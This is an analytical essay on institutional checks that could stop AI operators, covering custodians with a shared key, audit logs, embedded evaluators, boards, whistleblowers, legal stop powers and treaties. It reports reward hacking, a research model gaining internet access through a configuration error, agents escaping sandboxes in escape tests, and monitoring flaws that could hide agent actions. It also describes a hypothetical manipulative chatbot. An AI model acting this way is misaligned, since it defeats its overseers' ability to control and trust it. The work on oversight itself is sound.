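Anthropic disclosed at the end of August that it had interrupted its own work twice earlier in the year. In February it rolled back part of a model's training after discovering reward hacking, meaning the model was finding ways to score well without doing the task as intended. In April it froze some of its reinforcement learning environments. It did not tell the public about either decision at the time.

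OpenAI's longest reported pause followed in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that some agents had escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The company fixed the flaws they had used, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October.

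OpenAI announced this three weeks later, on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had described weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier that year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs.

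In August and September OpenAI gathered the main evidence and decided what to pause and when to resume. These decisions show that a company will sometimes interrupt valuable work for safety, but not whether OpenAI would have obeyed an order to do so, since there was none. The danger also came from models that behaved in ways OpenAI had not intended, and that could harm OpenAI as well as other people. Operators whose predictor does exactly what they want would not have this reason to pause.

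### Orders aimed at the operators

Courts and government agencies ended 99 of the 1,213 incidents in Perez's study, or about 8 per cent. The study records that these systems stopped, but not whether their operators gave up what they were using them for. A few American cases not among the 1,213 come closer to correcting the operators.

In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete a face-recognition model it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. Everalbum also had to delete the data it had improperly collected. If the Commission had required it to delete only the photographs, the company would have kept the ability to recognize faces that it had gained from them.

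A broader order in 2024 required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete the images it had collected for facial recognition, along with any models derived from them, and banned it from using such technology in its shops for five years. This is close to an order to give up a predictor, because one operator lost a capability that others could still use. But it was a mild test of whether operators would resist, since Rite Aid presumably did not need facial recognition to sell medicines.

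Both orders relied on the company to swear, under penalty of perjury, that it had deleted everything. Perez points out that an outsider cannot easily confirm the deletion, because a company can copy a model quickly, and further training can make the copy hard to recognise.

Companies can also obey the words of an order while defeating its purpose. A US court ordered Apple to let app developers link to ways of paying outside its system. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on the purchases, limited where the links could appear, and added a warning screen that the court found was designed to put people off. The court held Apple in contempt in 2025. An appeals court upheld that finding but narrowed the remedy, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to consider whether a company can be in contempt for violating an order's "spirit" when its text doesn't mention the conduct.

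Although the dispute did not involve AI, operators with a good predictor might respond to a court order in the same way. They could ask the predictor which forms of partial compliance a judge would accept and how much of their original plan each would preserve.

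## Which institutional checks could do the work of an off-switch

### What a working switch supplies

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give two conditions for a user to be in control of a machine. The machine must not improperly influence her decision to disengage it, and it must fully follow her instructions. A disinterested predictor should meet both conditions, but its operators may meet neither, because they can mislead a regulator about what they are doing and then ignore her order.

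The formal version is the three-part standard that Gunter and colleagues also describe. *H* = 0 means that the person asks for a shutdown, *S* = 0 means that the shutdown happens, and *U* is the benefit to her, where zero is neutral.

obedience: *P*(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1

vigilance: *H* = 0 whenever, given what she knows, E[*U*] < E[*U* if *S* = 0]

caution: E[*U* if *S* = 0] ≥ 0

Obedience extends to any other systems the first one has set up. Caution is also needed, because a system could otherwise make itself indispensable and leave a vigilant person with no reason to stop it.

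Carey and Everitt prove that a system which meets all three conditions does not harm the person on average. Whenever carrying on would be worse than stopping, she asks it to stop and it does, so she can expect to do at least as well as if she always stopped it. The caution condition ensures that always stopping it would not harm her.

A system meets these conditions only in relation to a particular person. A predictor might stop whenever its operators ask, even though a court has no way to stop it. For the court to have the same control, somebody must detect that the operators are doing harm, somebody must have the authority to order a stop, and somebody must be able to enforce the order if the operators refuse. Detection matters partly because it helps avoid stopping harmless operators. As Carey and Everitt point out, a person who knows nothing can still be vigilant by always asking for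 shutdown, and better information lets her ask less often.

An overseer lacks this kind of control over operators who decide for themselves when to stop. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user, works out what he really wants, and shuts down at the right times while disobeying him. He is safe only as long as it judges what he wants correctly, and if he came to care about being obeyed, it would not meet that wish. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were similar in one respect, because the company decided for itself when to stop.

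The checks that people have proposed for AI companies each supply part of what the court would need:

| Check | Detection | Authority to stop | Means to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided custody of the model | Only if custodians learn how operators use it | Yes | Yes, unless operators have a copy |
| Logged queries | Partial | No | No |
| Outside auditors and embedded evaluators | Within the agreed scope | No | No |
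| A company's board | If managers or staff inform it | Yes | Only if staff cooperate |
| Protected whistleblowers | Often good, because staff know the purpose | No | They can refuse to help |
| A legal power to stop | No | Yes | Through penalties or suppliers |
| An overseer's own access to the predictor | Helps to interpret other evidence | No | No |

### Five custodians

Suppose the ferry company may run its predictor only under a monthly permit, which lapses unless three of five custodians renew it. If the directors start using the predictor to deceive the ministry, any honest custodian who finds out will refuse to renew the permit, so the directors have to bribe, threaten or persuade three of the five.

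If they capture each custodian with probability 0.1, independently of the others, the chance that they get at least three is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

or about 0.9 per cent. Now add a 5 per cent chance of some event that captures all five together, such as a new government that replaces them with its friends. The total becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086 ≈ 0.058

or about 5.8 per cent, nearly seven times as high. Most of the obvious improvements then achieve very little:

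| Arrangement | Chance that the directors capture enough custodians |
|---|---|
| Five custodians, three must renew | 5.8% |
| Same, but each custodian's own risk falls from 10% to 5% | 5.1% |
| Nine custodians, five must renew | 5.1% |
| Five custodians, but the shared risk falls from 5% to 2.5% | 3.3% |

The designer of such a system should therefore spend less effort finding incorruptible people and more finding people whom no single minister appoints, no single donor pays and no single employer can dismiss. Relying on the same source of information can also be a weakness. If five custodians all depend on the directors to tell them how the predictor is used, one lie can fool all five.

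Cryptography can help enforce the permit. Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) describes a way to split a key into five pieces so that any three recover it and any two reveal nothing. Each custodian holds one point on a parabola, and the key is the height at which the curve crosses the vertical axis. It takes three points to determine the parabola, because infinitely many parabolas pass through any two. The custodians could encrypt the model with such a key and supply their pieces only when they renew the permit.

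The weakness is that the model has to be decrypted to run. If the directors control the computer at that moment, they can copy the model and ignore every later vote. The custodians would therefore need to control the machine as well as the key, perhaps by having someone other than the company host it.

### Reading the log

The custodians could check a log of the operators' questions to see what they are renewing. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* proposed a related check on the oracle itself, in which people would thoroughly test a random sample of its answers, chosen after it had given them. The oracle could not know which answers they would test, so it could not be honest only in those. Armstrong thought that testing a thousand answers would give a good estimate of its trustworthiness, however many questions it had answered.

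The same method works less well on operators. Suppose they ask a million questions a year and an auditor reads a random thousand. If 1 per cent of the questions serve a forbidden purpose, she should find about ten of them. But if only ten questions in the whole million do, the chance that her sample includes even one is about 1 per cent. A random audit is good at finding careless or routine abuse, like the FBI's batch searches, but is likely to miss a few decisive questions, like those that gave the ferry directors the three probabilities they needed to settle on lobbying.

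An overseer with access to the same predictor could do better by having it read the whole log and estimate how likely it is that someone who asked these forty questions in this order was trying to rig a tender. A disinterested predictor would not be biased towards the directors, and it could connect questions that look harmless separately. It would also raise false alarms. If 1 in 10,000 sets of questions is abusive, and the predictor flags every abusive set along with 1 per cent of the innocent ones, about 99 in 100 flags will be false, and somebody will still have to investigate them.

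The directors could also ask a different model their most revealing questions, so the log is complete only if they have no other good predictor. An older open-weight model might be enough for the few questions they most want to hide.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can look beyond the log to a company's code, documents and staff. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The arrangements they have since agreed to vary a good deal.

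OpenAI had already run a pilot with the evaluators METR and Redwood Research from 21 July to 11 August, which found flaws in its monitoring that OpenAI says it has patched. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each evaluator sent one researcher, who had an escort on site and used a device that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

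On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people working inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how removals affect its conclusions. To publish something it learns from talking to employees, Apollo must either establish it independently or get OpenAI to attest to it formally, although Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused.

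In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praised the choice of evaluators but argued that these terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under a later accord with the White House and did not mention Altman's pledge.

Anthropic has gone further with METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It has given up the right to block METR's reports and can ask for removals only in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

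But METR is the only evaluator with these rights. Some others conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic's first choice as an embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. The two companies run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work. A group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

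Anthropic compares the arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison holds for detecting problems, but a bank inspector reports to an authority that can fine the bank or restrict its business, whereas METR can only publish and hope that somebody acts.

The evaluators are also looking mainly for models that subvert their developers, not for people who misuse the models. Apollo will assess four claims at OpenAI: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it. A disinterested predictor ought to pass on all four, even if the company's executives were using it to outmanoeuvre a regulator, because it would still be doing what its developers wanted.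 To detect that misuse, evaluators would need access to the executives' questions and the decisions that followed.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

Unlike an evaluator, a board can dismiss those executives. On 17 November 2023, the non-profit board that controlled OpenAI removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then warned that they might leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within five days, and all but one of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

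Nobody seriously disputed the board's authority to remove Altman, but it lacked the means to enforce its decision because the people who made the company valuable could take their skills elsewhere. In Carey and Everitt's terms, the caution condition failed. Removing Altman threatened to destroy OpenAI, which gave directors who wanted to preserve the company and its mission a strong reason to reverse their decision.

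The directors also struggled to persuade others that they were right. They gave few details in public, so employees and investors had little to weigh against the damage they could see. A board that took away a predictor might face the same difficulty if its reasons were confidential.

The dispute was about who should run OpenAI, not whether to switch off a model, and the staff may have been right to want Altman back. Even so, it is the clearest test so far of a board's power over the head of a leading AI company. A board that expects to use that power would do well to work out beforehand who would run the predictor the next day and how many staff would stay.

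### When staff refuse

Although OpenAI's employees overturned a correction, employees can also supply one by refusing to cooperate. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that people who seized power in the past needed the cooperation of many others, including soldiers, officials and police, and that any of these groups could refuse. In August 1991, for example, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. The paper warns that advanced AI could remove this protection, because a leader who replaced soldiers and officials with loyal AI systems would have far fewer people to persuade.

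A predictor doesn't carry out its operators' plans. If the ferry directors want to bribe an official, somebody still has to deliver the money, and a general with perfect forecasts still needs troops. Those people can refuse, so there is less reason for alarm when AI supplies only advice, although the advice can make refusal less likely.

Suppose a plan needs ten people, any one of whom can stop it by refusing, and each refuses independently with probability 0.2. The plan then goes ahead with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. A predictor that helps the leader choose more compliant people might lower each one's chance of refusing to 0.05, which would raise the plan's chance of going ahead to 0.95¹⁰, or 60 per cent. If the predictor also suggests a version that needs only three people, the chance rises to 86 per cent.

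Large operations remain hard. Even at a refusal rate of 0.05, a plan that needs a hundred willing people has less than a 1 per cent chance of getting them all. In practice a leader can replace some people who refuse, but one refusal may encourage others. A predictor could help him replace people and stop refusals from spreading, for instance by identifying people to keep apart.

The protection is weakest against plans that look ordinary to the people who carry them out. An army officer can recognise an order to arrest the parliament, but a lobbyist who drafts one clause of a tender, or an analyst who lists undecided legislators, may see nothing to refuse. A predictor can help operators find such plans and divide them up so that few employees understand the whole.

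The employees who do understand it can explain to an overseer the events that a log only records. Whether they are willing to talk depends on what happens to those who do. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Balesni as writing that former colleagues were "afraid to speak".

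Outsiders cannot tell from this who is right about the dismissals. But if employees believe they may be fired for talking to evaluators, an embedded evaluator will learn less, whatever access the contract grants. Legal protection would help most if it covered disclosures made to a named overseer without the employer's permission, so that employees would not have to guess which conversations are safe. The overseer could then pass the information to someone who can order a stop.

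### Promises and legal powers

Companies can also promise in advance to stop, but an overseer can't enforce a promise that the operators can rewrite when keeping it puts them at a disadvantage. Anthropic's safety policy once included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026 and, as Semafor reported, would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The reasoning is like that of the rival ferry companies, each of which loses if it is the only one to give up its predictor.

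In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the agreement's four layers. Each company is to have controls on its models, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the team and the auditor.

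This chain from detection to authority is sensible on paper, but the government does not appoint the auditors, there is no common method of testing, and the companies will work out the standards among themselves. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). If a company's board committee reads an alarming report and does nothing, nobody outside the company gains any power to act.

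State laws have mostly aimed at disclosure. Anthropic supported transparency bills in California and New York, as well as SB 315 in Illinois. Disclosure can help an overseer notice a problem, but it does not give her the power to stop anything. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that by June 2026 Amodei had concluded that transparency was no longer enough. He called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and for a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, much as the US aviation regulator can ground aircraft.

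Such an agency would have the authority that evaluators lack. But Amodei wants the tests to cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up those dangers. A well-behaved predictor could pass them all and still help its owner corner a market or win an election. To stop that kind of use, the agency would need the power to suspend a particular operator's use of a model, as well as the model's release.

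Perez proposes that authorities should also be able to order an emergency stop of the infrastructure a system runs on, including data centres and cloud services. This would supply the means to stop a system when its operators refuse, because a cloud company can cut off a customer without the customer's help. It would work well against a predictor that needs thousands of rented chips, but badly against one that fits in the operators' own building. Perez would add a duty to keep every stopping point in working order, and a right for supervisors and independent evaluators to see the evidence needed to justify a stop. He also wants fallbacks that do not depend on AI, so that a stop does not deprive people of an essential service. For a hospital that relies on its predictor, such a fallback would help to meet the condition of caution.

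### Sharing control among countries

No national law can correct the government that would have to enforce it, so Bengio wants several countries to jointly control the most powerful AI. In his interview with Wiblin, he sketched a simple treaty under which countries that develop advanced AI would commit to doing so safely, not using it to dominate others economically, politically or militarily, and sharing its benefits. He would start with a group of countries and would like to include the whole world eventually.

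The ban on domination is the part of the treaty that applies to operators, and it would be the hardest to enforce. Inspectors might confirm how a country trained its predictor, but they would find it much harder to show that its diplomats had used forecasts to extract better terms from a poorer neighbour, because skilled diplomats do this without forecasts too. The treaty would need to define forbidden uses precisely enough for an inspector to recognise them.

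Bengio mentions both distributing power over AI among many parties and having countries decide together how to use it. These could lead to different arrangements. If ten countries each had an equally good predictor, none could foresee much more than the others, but anyone who wanted to stop the predictors would have to deal with ten governments. If the ten jointly controlled one predictor, they could vote to switch it off, but it would be a single target worth seizing, and the country that hosted its computers could send in its army to take it.

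The arithmetic of the five custodians also applies to countries that share control. Ten allies that depend on one powerful member for their defence do not cast ten independent votes, and elections that bring similar parties to power in several of them could change many votes in a short time. A mixture of allies and rivals would be harder to capture but also harder to assemble, and it might fail to agree on a renewal even when the predictor was doing only good.

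A group of countries with a shared predictor could also dominate everyone outside it. Bengio's promise to share the benefits is partly meant to prevent this, since he thinks the world would not be stable without it. Outsiders would have more reason to trust that promise if some of them were custodians.

### Overseers who abuse the stop

Each of these checks gives power over the operators to someone who may misuse it. A government could suspend an opposition party's predictor a month before an election. A rival among the ferry company's custodians could vote against renewal to win the tender. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that people may give harmful instructions to an obedient system. They suggest that control through a democratic process would be better than control by one user, though a democracy can also make improper requests.

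Requiring more custodians to agree before a permit is renewed makes it harder for operators to capture the process, but easier for custodians to shut down the predictor wrongly. If all five had to agree, and operators had an independent 10 per cent chance of capturing each one, the chance of capturing all five would be 1 in 100,000. But any one custodian could then block renewal. If each had a 10 per cent chance of refusing for a bad reason, the permit would lapse wrongly 41 per cent of the time. If three of five were enough to renew, at least three would have to refuse wrongly for the permit to lapse, and the chance of that is again about 0.9 per cent.

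Operators also need to know why someone has stopped them. When the US government made Anthropic restrict two models in June, it never published its directive. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as Perez quotes it. Published reasons, a quick appeal and an expiry date for emergency orders would make abuse harder and give honest operators more reason to comply, since they could expect a mistaken order to end.

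An appeal takes time, however, and operators who keep the predictor while they wait can use it to plan the appeal. It would be safer to suspend its use first, hear the appeal within days, and compensate the operators if the order proves wrong.

### Overseers whom the operators can predict

Operators with a strong predictor may know what an overseer will do before she does. If the predictor helps the directors find the right approach to each custodian and raises their chance of capturing each one from 10 to 20 per cent, their chance of capturing at least three rises from 0.9 to 5.8 per cent. This increase is as large as the one from the shared risk, even though the custodians are still independent of one another.

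An overseer can make some of her choices unpredictable by making them at random. Suppose the directors keep a forbidden copy of the predictor at one of two sites, and an inspector can visit only one each month. If she follows habits that the predictor anticipates 90 per cent of the time, she finds the copy on 10 per cent of her visits. If she tosses a fair coin, she finds it on half of them, and a better predictor would not help the directors. Drawing new custodians by lot each month from a large pool would also give the operators less time to influence them.

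The overseer cannot decide everything by coin toss. A judge has to decide cases on their merits, so a good predictor may forecast the rulings, and a regulator's budget and staff are often public. In these matters the overseer's best defence is probably an equally good predictor. She could ask it how a company would get around a proposed order, then close the most likely routes before issuing the order. The operators may still find a route she missed, particularly if they can ask many more questions than she can.

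### Who presses the button

A technical switch can also fail because people don't use it. Perez recounts that in February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Surveillance video showed riders passing him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, but the man died ten days later.

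The danger was visible, everyone there had the authority to act, and the button worked. The same thing could happen with a predictor if an evaluator assumed the board had seen her report, the board was waiting for the regulator, and the regulator assumed the evaluator would have called if it were urgent. One remedy is to give a named person the duty to decide by a set date, and to require a written reason if she lets the predictor continue.

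Under the custodians' permit, by contrast, the predictor stops unless enough custodians renew the permit. This makes neglect much less dangerous when operators are doing harm, but more dangerous when people depend on the predictor. The custodians of a hospital's predictor might renew the permit every month without looking at the log because they are afraid of letting it lapse.
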